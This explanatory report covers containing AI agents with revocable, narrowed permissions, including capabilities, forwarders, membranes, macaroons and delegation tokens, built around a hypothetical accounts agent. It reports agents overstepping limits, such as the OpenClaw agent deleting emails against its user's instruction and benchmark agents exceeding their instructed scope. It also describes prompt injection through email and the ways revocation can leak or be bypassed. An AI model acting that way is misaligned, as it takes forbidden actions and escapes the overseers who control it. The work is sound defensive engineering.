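# Revocable and Narrowed Permissions for Containing AI Agents

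## What does it mean to restrict an AI agent without shutting it down?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls, which are requests to read, write, send, pay for or run something outside the model. An agent's overseer is the person or system entitled to change what it may do. An overseer who sees an agent misbehave can switch it off, or can withdraw or narrow some of its access and let it carry on with the rest, just as a bank can block a card for foreign purchases without closing the account. Computer scientists have studied how to limit and withdraw the access of ordinary programs since the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary for restricting agents comes from that work.

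### How text becomes an effect

A language model produces text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, and other software runs the operation and returns the result. A developer's application sends the model a task and a description of each available tool. The model replies with the name of a tool and some arguments, such as a payment tool with a payee and an amount. The application runs the operation and sends back the output. The model then requests the next operation, and the loop continues until it replies without a tool call.

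Partial restriction is possible because whoever controls the software between the model's request and the operation can refuse one kind of request and still serve the others. For example, a model without a payment tool can still write "pay this supplier $4,000", but no payment will go through.

For most tools, that software is the developer's own application. But Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and the application normally receives those calls only after they have finished. A check in the application comes too late to stop them, so a developer who wants to prevent them has to leave the tool switched off from the start.

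### An invented example: the accounts agent

A hypothetical company's accounts department uses an agent that reads the department's mail and ledger, pays invoices of up to 5,000 dollars each, and can hand work to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts and instructs. For some months it matches invoices to ledger entries, lists the discrepancies and pays what is due. Then it starts paying round sums to payees nobody in the department recognises. The finance manager, who is the agent's overseer, wants the payments to stop today, but she has to close the month's books in three days and wants the bookkeeping to continue.

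How easily she can have both depends on how the company gave the agent its access in the first place.

### Why agents hold more access than they need

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to let it log in as an employee or through a service account (an account made for software). The agent then has all of the account's permissions. Ordinary programs have worked this way for decades. Habitat Chronicles (2017) explains that when someone clicks "Save" in Microsoft Word, the operating system checks whether the user may write to the file, but not whether Word should.

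*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses the card game Solitaire to show how much more access a program can have than it needs. The game only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save to one file. But it runs with all of its user's access, so it could search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

A program has ambient authority when its permissions come from the account it runs under, regardless of its task. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare this to a building whose doors have no keys and open by themselves for the right person. Because nobody has to choose which permission to use, people can overlook the question of which one the task requires.

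An AI agent is far more likely than a program like Solitaire to use access it doesn't need, because it picks its next step from the text it has just read. Solitaire mostly just plays cards because its code contains nothing else. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, gives the example of an agent connected to a file system, a database, a mailbox and a command line. The agent has the combined access of all four, and an instruction planted in an email can lead it to run a command on the machine because nothing restricts requests that come from email to the mail tools.

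Miller and colleagues point to a practical obstacle to giving every agent its own narrow account. A list of who may use a resource has to name its users, and somebody has to keep the names current, so administrators prefer to name things that rarely change, such as employees. An agent that runs for twenty minutes and creates two sub-agents is hard to keep track of on such a list. Some cloud platforms now issue an identity to each agent, but this eases the problem only if the company gives that identity fewer permissions than the old account had.

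### Instructed scope, permission and authority

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed all the processes.

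Her message told the agent it could read and suggest. That was its *instructed scope*, which is what someone has told the agent it may do, whether or not anything enforces it. The agent's *permissions*, the access rights that the surrounding system enforces, also allowed it to delete.

OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule, but Yue said the agent lost her instruction when its software condensed an overlong session. An instruction is text in the model's input, and it works only while the model still has it and follows it. Which explanation is right matters much less for restricting this agent than for building a better one, because a read-only connection to the mailbox would have blocked the deletions in either case. The agent could still have done its task of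 suggesting deletions, which required only reading.

Yue's case is not isolated. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 test tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Every task was designed to leave the out-of-scope action technically possible, along with a way to finish the job properly. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents went outside their instructed scope in 19.2% of the runs, and even the best combination did so in 10.5%. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, from 19.3% to 19.1%.

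Every task is derived from a known failure and includes some pressure to overstep, so these figures don't represent the rates to expect in ordinary use. They still show that an instruction alone doesn't reliably stop an agent from overstepping.

The meaning of "permission" varies between fields. *DelegationBench* (2026), a related test, uses it to mean the user's approval, and covers harmless actions that the agent can take but that the user may not have approved. Security engineers use the word only for what a system enforces, and this report uses it in that sense from here on.

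*Authority* is broader than permission because it covers everything an agent can bring about, directly or through other programs, people and agents. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission.

The finance manager could have the same problem. Suppose she removes the accounts agent's permission to pay, but last week the agent passed a payment permission to its sub-agent. The accounts agent can still ask the sub-agent to pay, so it has kept the authority to pay despite losing the permission. Miller and Shapiro observe that a chart of who holds which permissions can reliably rule out someone eventually gaining access, but can otherwise show only that they might. If no chain of permitted contacts leads from the agent to the bank, the agent cannot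 cause a payment through those systems. If there is a chain, whether the agent can cause a payment depends on how everything along it behaves.

### Access lists and capabilities

A system can record permissions in two quite different ways. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define an access control list as a list of those authorised to have access to some object, and a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. (AI researchers also use "capability" for a model's skill, which has nothing to do with this.)

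With an access control list, the company's payment system has an entry for the accounts department's service account, and every program logged in under that account can use the system. If the manager deletes the entry, she stops the agent's odd payments but also the payroll run, which uses the same account. With capabilities, the agent holds a token that identifies the payment system and permits payments up to 5,000 dollars, and the payroll program holds a separate token. The manager can then revoke or narrow the agent's token without affecting payroll.

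Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that show the same contrast on a small scale. Both copy the contents of `foo.txt` to `bar.txt`. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names, and because a user might type any names, the program needs access to all the user's files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open, so the program needs access only to those two files.

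Three operations on capabilities matter for restricting agents.

- *Attenuation* derives a weaker capability from a stronger one. From "pay up to 5,000 dollars" the manager could derive "pay up to 200 dollars, to these six suppliers".
- *Delegation* passes some of one's permissions to another agent or program, as when the accounts agent lets its sub-agent read the March invoices.
- *Revocation* makes a capability that someone has already handed out stop working. The manager revokes the payment capability at noon, and a payment at one minute past fails.

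An owner can revoke access in a capability system by handing out a forwarder instead of a direct reference. The forwarder is an object that passes requests on until the owner switches it off. A membrane does the same for every further reference that passes through it. Miller and colleagues therefore call it a myth that capability systems cannot revoke access, which many researchers had believed because nobody can remove a reference that a program already holds.

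### The confused deputy

Capabilities also address a problem that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy*, based on experience at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The compiler had permissions from both its operators and its user, but it could not specify which to use for each file.

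A confused deputy is a program misled into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler one capability for the statistics file and have the user supply another for the output. A user without a capability for the billing file then cannot make the compiler write to it.

If a stranger's email persuades the accounts agent to pay a false invoice, the agent becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its access to the company's money for someone who has none. Semgrep's claim that capabilities leave "no confused deputies" is too strong for agents. Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so a programmer could tie each capability in it to one purpose, but a language model chooses among all its capabilities based on what it reads, including the stranger's email. Even for ordinary programs, Miller and colleagues claimed only that removing ambient authority makes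 the confusion avoidable, and that a badly written program can still become confused.

It helps more if the agent does not hold the dangerous capability while it reads untrusted text. In Semgrep's worked example, an agent that summarises quarterly reports gets a capability to read one folder for five minutes. One report contains an instruction to delete all files. The agent tries to follow the instruction, but the server refuses because the agent holds no capability to delete anything.

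### The component that refuses

All of this depends on a reference monitor, a component that checks each request before it takes effect and refuses those that aren't allowed. For the accounts agent, it could be a payment gateway that compares every payment with the current limits. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a control from the US standards agency NIST that requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, to be used on every request, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test. NIST leaves this control out of its standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems.

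Complete mediation, the condition that no effect can occur without passing the reference monitor, is easy to lose. If the company's bank also accepts payments by a route the gateway does not cover, the manager's new limit does little to restrict the agent, even if the gateway works perfectly.

### From leaving alone to stopping

The finance manager has several options between doing nothing and shutting the agent down. Microsoft and others now build graded controls of this kind into their products.

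| Response | What the accounts agent can still do | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Everything | The odd payments continue |
| Remove one permission | Read mail and the ledger, use the sub-agent | Staff must pay invoices; the sub-agent may still be able to pay |
| Require approval | Prepare payments, which wait for a person | A hurried person may approve a bad one |
| Allow reading only | Read mail and the ledger, report to staff | Staff may act on a misleading report |
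| Isolate | Run, with no connection to mail, ledger, bank or sub-agent | The bookkeeping halts |
| Stop | Nothing | The bookkeeping halts; a sub-agent may still be running |

The rows run roughly from mild to severe, but the order is not firm. An approval step restricts the agent less than removing a single permission does if the approver is inattentive. Stopping the accounts agent is also less final than it looks, because if the sub-agent holds its own payment capability, the manager has to revoke that separately.

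Some evidence favours approval. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. But the agents decided whether to ask, so the difference may only reflect more careful agents asking more often. An approval step in the payment gateway would not leave that decision to the agent.

The obvious way to meet the manager's stated aim is to revoke the payment permission for both the agent and the sub-agent and leave read access in place. But she still does not know why the payments went wrong. If false invoices in the mail misled the agent, it is matching those same invoices against the ledger for the month-end close. Whether she should narrow its access or stop it then depends partly on whether anyone will check that work.

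## How can a program hand out access that it can later narrow or take back?

The finance manager can take back the accounts agent's access to the bank only if the agent reaches the bank through something she controls, which a programmer has to set up before the agent starts work. The standard designs for this come from a way of building software in which a reference to a thing is also the permission to use it. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) proposed the idea for operating systems, and *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) developed it for programming languages.

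### References as permissions

In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the supervisor (the part of an operating system that runs other programs) kept a list of capabilities for each program. A program could act only on the things in its list.

In Miller's version, a system consists of objects, which are pieces of code with private data. The ledger, the mailbox and the bank connection could each be an object. One object can affect another only by sending it a request, and it needs a reference to that object to do so. Once the system is running, an object can get a new reference in only three ways.

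- *Creation.* Whoever creates an object gets the first reference to it. When the accounts agent starts a sub-agent, it alone can reach the sub-agent at first.
- *Endowment.* The creator can build references it already holds into the new object. The agent can start the sub-agent with a reference to the March invoices.
- *Introduction.* An object that can reach two others can send one of them a reference to the other. The company's software can reach both the agent and the ledger, so it can pass the agent a reference to the ledger.

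Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins the agent to the payroll system, nothing the agent does can create one. If every chain from the agent to the bank runs through a single object, the manager only has to control that object.

A language model cannot hold a reference itself, but the software around it can keep a table for each agent that pairs names such as "ledger" and "pay" with references. When the model writes a name, the software looks it up in the agent's table. If the model writes "payroll" and the table has no such entry, the request fails. Saying that an agent holds a reference means that its table contains one.

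Plain data works differently because, in Miller's model, anyone who can work out a number has that number, whether it is 7 or somebody's private key. If the bank accepts a password, the agent can get access by reading the password in an email, without any introduction. Signed tokens are also data, and they need their own protections.

The rules hold only if the programming language gives code no way around them. Miller's examples of languages that fail this test are C++, which lets a program turn an integer into a reference, and Java, where objects can communicate through shared global variables. Ordinary Python lets code inspect the private variables of other code. This hardly matters for an agent that only makes tool calls, but an agent that writes and runs its own Python in the same process as the company's safeguards may be able to bypass them.

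### A read-only wrapper

The accounts agent has to read the ledger but has no need to change it. Suppose the ledger object can list a month's entries and can return an account object, which accepts requests to show its balance or to post a new entry. A programmer can put a smaller object in front of it:

```
make_reader(ledger):
    return object:
        entries(month):  return the text of ledger.entries(month)
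        balance(name):   return ledger.account(name).balance()
```

The company's software calls `make_reader` and puts the wrapper it returns in the agent's table under the name "ledger". When the agent asks for the March entries, the wrapper fetches them and returns the text. When the agent tries to post an entry, the request fails because the wrapper has no such operation. The wrapper holds a reference to the real ledger, but the agent cannot access that reference.

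Miller and Shapiro treat all restricted access as full access to a different object. The agent has full access to an object that can only read the ledger, rather than restricted access to the ledger itself.

The wrapper limits what the agent can do with the ledger, but as written, it will keep answering requests for as long as the agent holds it.

### Why a direct reference is hard to take back

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, examined what happens when someone who has granted access comes to trust the recipient less. If a manager sends an agent a weaker capability to replace a stronger one, the agent can keep both and use either, so it loses no access.

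She could try to delete the old capability. Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor had an instruction that let a program remove a capability from the list of a program it had created. But Redell pointed out that copies may have reached programs outside her control, and that a program that keeps running can move its copies around while she searches for them. A ban on copying would fix this, but it would also stop the agent from passing any capabilities to its sub-agent.

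Redell also considered letting an object's owner change the object's identity, which invalidates every existing reference to it at once. If the manager did that to the bank connection, she would stop the agent and its sub-agent, but also the payroll run.

### A forwarder with an off switch

What does work is to hand out a forwarder, which Redell called a caretaker. The pseudocode below follows Miller's version.

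```
make_forwarder(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = object:
        any request:
            if not enabled: fail "revoked"
            return target's answer to the same request
    switch = object:
        off():  enabled = false
        on():   enabled = true
    return forwarder, switch
```

The function creates two objects that share the variable `enabled`. The company's software gives the agent the forwarder for the bank connection and gives the manager the switch. While `enabled` is true, the agent can use the forwarder as if it were the bank connection. At noon the manager calls `off()`, and the agent's next payment fails while payroll keeps running.

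The agent plays no part in revocation. Miller and colleagues stress that it still holds its reference to the forwarder, but the reference is now useless. Redell's problem of tracking down copies also disappears, because every copy leads to the same forwarder.

Miller's version has both `on()` and `off()`, so the manager can suspend payments while she looks into them. In an earlier version by Miller and Shapiro, the switch instead erases the forwarder's reference to the target. That is safer if she never wants to restore access, because an attacker who later gets hold of the switch cannot turn access back on.

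One of Redell's objections was the delay from making an extra call whenever a program used a piece of memory. Miller and colleagues report that two later operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, avoided most of this delay by caching where each chain of forwarders led. The delay barely matters for an AI agent, since a model usually takes far longer to write a request than a forwarder takes to check it.

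Forwarders also make incidents harder to investigate. Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone allowed to use a given object. Miller and Shapiro point out that such a list would leave out anyone who reaches the object through a forwarder. The bank connection's list would include the forwarder but not the accounts agent, so the company needs its own record of who received each forwarder.

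### What happens to the sub-agent

Suppose the accounts agent has passed its payment access to the sub-agent. The accounts agent never held a direct reference to the bank connection, so it could pass on only the forwarder. When the manager switches the forwarder off, she cuts off both agents' payment access, even if she didn't know the sub-agent had a copy.

This also means she cannot use the switch to stop only one of them. She would need two forwarders to do that, each with its own switch. Redell recommended separate caretakers because a single caretaker serving several holders would have to tell its callers apart and keep a list of what each was allowed to do. The company's software could issue a new forwarder each time the agent starts a sub-agent, and send its switch to the manager.

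The agent can also put its own forwarder in front of the one it received and give that to a sub-agent. In Redell's design, a request that passes through several forwarders has only the privileges that all of them allow. For example, if the manager's forwarder limits payments to 5,000 dollars and the agent's limits them to 500, the sub-agent can pay up to 500. If the manager then lowers her limit to 200, the sub-agent's limit also falls to 200. The agent can cut off the sub-agent, and the manager can cut off both.

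Capability designers disagree about whether revoking an agent's access should always revoke the access it passed on to others. In the mailing-list discussion *Delegation technologies*, Karp (2026) argued that it must, because otherwise an agent that has lost its access could keep acting through a "sock puppet". Rob Meijer described an alternative in which the original owner takes over the delegations and decides which to keep. Karp replied that owners rarely know who the recipients are. Miller, who works on the JavaScript capability system Endo, also wants users to be able to revoke selectively.

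Karp's rule is clearly right for the accounts agent's access to payments, but it has a drawback for the ledger. A sub-agent halfway through matching the March invoices loses its access when the agent does. If the manager has kept a record of the delegations, she can give the sub-agent a new read-only reference so it can finish.

### How a forwarder leaks, and how a membrane stops it

A forwarder controls only the requests that go through it. Suppose the agent's job does include posting entries, so the company gives it a forwarder for the whole ledger instead of the read-only wrapper. The agent asks for the rent account. The forwarder passes the request to the ledger and passes back the account object that the ledger returns. The agent now holds a direct reference to the rent account.

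When the manager switches the forwarder off, the agent can no longer request anything from the ledger. But it can still post entries to the rent account, because those requests don't go through the forwarder.

Miller and Shapiro mention this only in a footnote, where they say that the simple caretaker relies on the target not giving out direct access to itself. In his thesis Miller offers the membrane for cases where nobody can rely on that. Yang (2013), in a blog post, traces the name to a figure in the thesis, though he couldn't rule out earlier uses. A membrane wraps every reference that crosses it:

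```
make_membrane(target):
    enabled = true
    wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return object:
            any request:
                if not enabled: fail "revoked"
                send x the same request, with each argument wrapped
                return wrap(x's answer)
    switch = object:
        off():  enabled = false
        on():   enabled = true
    return wrap(target), switch
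```

The agent again asks for the rent account. The ledger returns the account object, but this time `wrap` puts a new forwarder around it before it reaches the agent. The agent can post an entry through that forwarder. If the account object returns another object, such as the entry just posted, the agent gets a forwarder for that as well. All the forwarders check the same `enabled` variable, so when the manager calls `off()`, the agent loses access to the ledger, the rent account and the entry together.

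The membrane wraps arguments because references can also leak in the other direction. The agent might ask the ledger to send notices to the agent's inbox object. With a plain forwarder, the ledger would then hold a direct reference to the inbox, and could use it to send the agent direct references to accounts even after the manager had cut the agent off. With a membrane, the ledger gets only a wrapped inbox, which stops working when the manager cuts the agent off.

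Miller describes his short version as secure but not yet efficient. It also mishandles some ordinary requests, such as moving money from the rent account to the travel account. The agent has to pass two wrapped accounts back to the ledger, but the code above wraps them again, so the ledger doesn't recognise them as its own. Practical membranes remove the wrapper when an object returns to the side it came from. Yang notes that this skips a security check, which is acceptable only because nothing outside the object's own side can reach the unwrapped object. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* gives machine-checked specifications for both the caretaker and the membrane.

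Agents raise a problem that Miller's code doesn't address. Most tools return text to a model, and a membrane lets text through unchanged, even when it works as a reference. If the ledger software returns a web link that opens the rent account for anyone who has it, the agent can keep using the link after the manager has switched everything off. To prevent this, the programmer has to recognise such links and replace them with entries in the agent's table, or make the linked service check the manager's switch.

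### Changing the rule while the agent works

The manager may not want to stop payments altogether. A forwarder can hold a rule as well as an on-off variable, and she can change the rule at any time.

```
make_payer(bank):
    limit = 5000
    payees = anyone
    payer = object:
        pay(payee, amount):
            if amount > limit or payee is not in payees: fail "not permitted"
            return bank.pay(payee, amount)
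    control = object:
        set(new_limit, new_payees):  limit = new_limit; payees = new_payees
    return payer, control
```

The agent holds `payer` and the manager holds `control`. At noon she sets the limit to 200 dollars and restricts the payees to six known suppliers. The agent keeps the same reference and makes the same kind of request, without a restart. But a 900-dollar payment that would have gone through in the morning now fails, and so does a 50-dollar payment to a payee outside the six. The new limits apply at once to any sub-agent that holds the same reference.

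Redell described live narrowing in 1974. The agent holds a capability to call a caretaker, which uses another capability on the agent's behalf. When the owner trusts the agent less, the owner gives the caretaker a weaker capability. Karp wrote in 2026 that he couldn't think of a system that lets anyone attenuate a capability already granted, but he and Redell are partly talking about different things, since Redell's scheme reduces what the agent can achieve by calling the caretaker without altering the agent's own capability. In the same discussion as Karp, Miller called revocation "temporal attenuation", since the holder has all of the target's authority until someone shuts it off.

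An overseer cares about what the agent can achieve, so narrowing its access while it runs is a real option, but only if a programmer prepared for it. Chris Hibbert, who has used several capability systems, said in the discussion that attenuation was trivial in all of them, while revocation took extra work and some subsystems didn't support it. A read-only wrapper takes a few lines of code, but a revocable one needs a second object for the owner, a way to manage it, and sometimes cooperation from whoever wrote the original.

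Three details decide whether the new rule does what the manager wants.

The limit in the code applies to each payment, so an agent with a 200-dollar limit can still pay out 5,000 dollars in 25 payments. To limit the total, the forwarder has to keep a running sum.

`control` is more powerful than `payer`, since whoever holds it can raise the limit as well as lower it. The agent's table must never contain `control` or any tool that would let the agent change the manager's settings.

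The tool description given to the model may also still list the payment limit as 5,000 dollars. The forwarder blocks payments over the new limit either way, but the agent will waste fewer attempts if someone updates the description.

### What revocation cannot undo

Miller's membrane code leaves data unwrapped because, according to a comment in the code, data provides only "irrevocable knowledge". By noon the agent has read three months of invoices, including the suppliers' bank details. Switching off its access to the ledger keeps it from reading more, but what it has already read may remain in its context or in files it has saved. If the manager is worried that those details might get out, she has to restrict the ways the agent can send information, such as email and web access.

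The forwarder can refuse payments after noon, but only the bank or the payee can return money that left the account before then. A payment the forwarder is already processing at noon may still go through.

References that the agent got by another route also keep working. Redell describes a program that received capabilities for the same object from two other programs, where revoking one capability should not affect the other. This is right when both grants were deliberate, but the manager's switch then controls only the references she handed out.

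Miller and Shapiro conclude from this that Alice can give Bob access to something and later withdraw it, but she cannot impose a policy on him that requires taking away rights he already had from elsewhere. She can, however, set up a new environment whose contents she decides, and let Bob's program start there with only what she gives it. For the company, this means starting the agent with an empty table and adding forwarders one at a time. Wrapping the bank connection achieves much less if the agent already has free access to the department's systems.

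### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that runs an agent and carries out its requests) that applies many of these ideas to language-model agents. It is for agents that can change themselves while they work, by loading new instructions, writing new tools or starting child agents. Its central rule is that such changes may widen what an agent can ask for, but not what it is authorised to do to things that already exist. For example, an agent that writes a payment tool still needs a payment capability to pay anyone.

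A capability in Agent libOS is a record that the runtime keeps. It lists the resource, the rights, the issuer and the holder, and can include an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. An agent can pass on only the same rights or fewer, and the runtime records the chain of delegation.

Agent libOS checks permissions in the function that accesses the file, repository or remote service, whereas Miller's patterns would rely on a forwarder. A check in the tool the model sees would be easier to avoid, because an agent may have several tools that reach the same resource. The runtime checks again just before it calls an outside service, in case something has changed since it prepared the request. Human approval is an additional requirement and cannot replace a missing capability.

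The design also addresses a problem that the three patterns do not solve. Agents that run for days save their state so that they can resume after a crash. If the manager revokes a permission on Tuesday and someone restores Monday's saved copy on Wednesday, a runtime that restored everything in the copy would bring the permission back. In Agent libOS, a revocation overrides whatever the saved copy contains.

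Zhang first tested the runtime with fixed scripts in place of a model, so that the results would depend only on the checks. All 33 tasks passed both the success and the safety criteria. Unauthorised effects and wrongful refusals were both 0 out of 119. With a real model, all 12 runs of the main workflows were safe and completed the work correctly. These are small numbers from a single model configuration, and the scripts cover only the attacks their author thought of. The results show that the checks work as designed on those cases, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent would find a way around them.

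Zhang doesn't claim that Agent libOS can reverse effects outside itself, or that it isolates programs as strongly as an operating system kernel can. Some tools are separate programs that run on the same machine under the runtime operator's account. The runtime can control whether an agent may call such a program, but once started, the program has all of that account's permissions.

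## How are narrowed permissions passed between organisations and between agents?

Forwarders and membranes work inside software that one company controls. Suppose the accounts agent now gives some of its invoice matching to sub-agent B, which an outside bookkeeping firm runs on its own servers, and the company keeps its ledger with an online accounting service. The company cannot put a reference in sub-agent B's table, because the bookkeeping firm runs the software that keeps the table.

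### Why a reference does not work across the internet

The accounting service does not control sub-agent B's table either. It receives messages over the internet, so a reference reaches it only as a string of characters, which anyone can copy, alter or make up.

The service therefore needs strings that outsiders cannot guess or forge. It can issue a long random number and keep its own record of what that number permits. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) calls this an opaque token. A certificate instead carries the details of the permission and a signature that reveals any change to them.

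The company also wants to give sub-agent B less access than the accounts agent has. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways to do this. The company can run a proxy that receives sub-agent B's requests and passes on those it allows. It can ask the accounting service to issue a new, weaker token. Or it can make the weaker token itself from the one it already has.

A proxy is a forwarder with a network address, so the finance manager can switch it off or change its limits at any time. But the company has to keep a server running to carry all of sub-agent B's traffic, and every request takes longer.

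### OAuth scopes

Most web services that let a program act for a user use a framework called OAuth 2.0. An authorization server issues an access token, and the program attaches it to each request. The token has scopes, which are names for kinds of access, such as "read the ledger" or "make payments" at an accounting service. The service refuses any request that the scopes don't cover.

A program that passes on only part of its access must first exchange its token at the authorization server for one with fewer scopes. The server can record every exchange and refuse any of them, which is useful to an overseer. But the server must be reachable each time, and Birgisson and colleagues note that a program's developer normally has to register with it beforehand. Both requirements are awkward for an agent that starts sub-agents at several firms and needs each of them for a few seconds.

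People often paste their own token into an agent's prompt as a shortcut. Zagidulin and Caballero point out that the agent then acts as that person. Nobody can tell from the logs which of them did what, or revoke the agent's access without also revoking the person's.

### How to derive a macaroon

A macaroon is a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. It consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a tag that protects the list.

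The tag comes from HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string from the message, but nobody else can feasibly produce it or use it to work out the key.

The accounting service picks a secret key *K* and an identifier *id*, and computes the first tag. Each caveat then produces a new tag, with the previous tag serving as the key:

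```
s0 = HMAC(K, id)
si = HMAC(s(i-1), caveat i)
```

Say the service gives the accounts agent a macaroon with the identifier `ledger-0417`, no caveats and the tag s0. It permits everything the ledger can do. The agent wants to hand sub-agent B much less, so it adds three caveats:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "ledger-0417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read ledger only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "until 17:00")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "for sub-agent B")
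```

It sends sub-agent B the identifier, the three caveats and s3. It does not send s0, s1 or s2.

When sub-agent B asks to read the March entries at 16:30, it attaches this macaroon. The service looks up *K* from the identifier, computes s0 to s3, and compares its own s3 with the one it received. If they match, nobody has tampered with the list. The service then checks each caveat against the request, which is a read, arrives before 17:00, and comes from sub-agent B. The service allows the request, although it has never seen this macaroon before. It would refuse the same request at 17:05, and any request to post an entry, whatever the time.

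Suppose sub-agent B tries to remove or loosen a caveat. If it deletes "for sub-agent B", the service will accept only the tag s2, which sub-agent B doesn't have and can't compute from s3. If it changes 17:00 to 20:00, it needs s1 to compute the tags that follow, which it also lacks. It can add a fourth caveat, "until 20:00", using only s3, but the service requires every caveat to hold, so access still ends at 17:00.

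Deriving a macaroon is also fast. Birgisson and colleagues measured about 55 microseconds to add a caveat in Python, on hardware that was ordinary at the time. An agent could make a separate macaroon for every tool call without a noticeable delay.

### What the tag does not protect

The tag keeps a caveat's wording intact, but the service must be able to understand and check the caveat. It can check "until 17:00" against its own clock, but to check "for sub-agent B" it needs a way to tell who is asking. If it has none, anyone who copies the macaroon can use it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest a caveat that requires each request to include a message signed with a particular private key, so the service could demand sub-agent B's signature.

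Checking a macaroon also requires *K*, and anyone who has *K* can make a macaroon with any caveats or none. The accounting service can safely check its own macaroons, but it can't let the bank or the bookkeeping firm check those macaroons without also letting them forge new ones.

### Caveats that need someone else's consent

A caveat can also require confirmation from another service. For instance, the company could add "only if the finance department's approval service confirms". Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat and consider it their main innovation.

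To add a third-party caveat, the company's software chooses a new random key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The approval service can decrypt one copy, which comes with the condition that service should check. The software encrypts the other copy with the macaroon's current tag, which the accounting service can recompute and use to decrypt it.

Before using the macaroon, sub-agent B sends the first copy of the random key to the approval service. If the condition holds, the approval service returns a second macaroon, called a discharge, whose chain of tags starts from that key. Sub-agent B attaches both macaroons to its request. The accounting service decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to check the discharge. It can do this without contacting the approval service or having a description of the condition.

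This lets the manager revoke access almost as she could with a forwarder, but without a proxy. She tells the approval service to stop issuing discharges, and sub-agent B loses access when its last discharge expires. This only works if someone has added the caveat to the macaroon before she needs to revoke access.

### Why a weaker token does not restrict the agent that made it

The accounts agent computed s3 from s0, and it still has s0. If it starts to misbehave, the limits it put on sub-agent B do not restrict its own access. Sending it a read-only macaroon would not help either, because the agent could keep using the original. Redell made the same point about capabilities.

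Attenuation restricts anyone who receives the weaker token and has no access to the stronger one, so it protects the company from sub-agent B. To narrow the accounts agent's permissions while it is running, the manager has to act on the token that agent already holds.

She can have it revoked and replaced. If the accounting service keeps each macaroon's key in a database, it can delete the entry for `ledger-0417`, and every macaroon derived from that key stops working. It then issues the accounts agent a weaker macaroon. Sub-agent B also needs a replacement, even if it has done nothing wrong, because its macaroon came from the same key.

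Alternatively, the service can change its own rules without changing the token. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that adds a delete operation. Old macaroons that don't mention operations would then permit deletion, so the service refuses to delete anything unless a newer macaroon explicitly allows it. An accounting service could use the same method to refuse postings made with any macaroon based on `ledger-0417`, whatever its caveats permit.

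If the company's own software holds the accounts agent's token and the model writes only the name "ledger", the software can also swap the strong token for a weak one between two tool calls. This works as long as no log, prompt or other agent contains a copy of the strong token.

### The IETF draft on agent tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format for agents that pass work to other agents. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. The draft's status page lists it as an individual submission, which means no IETF working group has adopted it. The current version, 01, is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December 2026.

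Niyikiza's tokens use public-key signatures, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check but not forge them. Each token lists the tools its holder may use, the permitted arguments for each tool, an expiry time and the holder's own public key. A holder makes a child token by signing it with the holder's private key. The child also contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a parent meant for another task.

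The central rule is that a child's permissions must fit inside its parent's. If *C*(*T*) is the set of all tool calls that token *T* permits, then *C*(child) ⊆ *C*(parent). Suppose the company lets sub-agent B pay one supplier directly:

| | Accounts agent's token | Sub-agent B's token |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read ledger, pay | Pay |
| Payee | One of six suppliers | Supplier A only |
| Amount | At most 5,000 dollars | At most 200 dollars |
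| Expires | 18:00 | 17:00 |

The reference monitor in front of the payment system receives both tokens with every request. It checks the signatures, then compares the tokens line by line. Sub-agent B's token can list only tools that appear in the parent token, and its payee must be on the parent's list. Its maximum can't be higher than the parent's, and it can't expire later. If the accounts agent had written a maximum of 6,000 dollars into the child token, the signature would be valid but the monitor would still refuse the payment.

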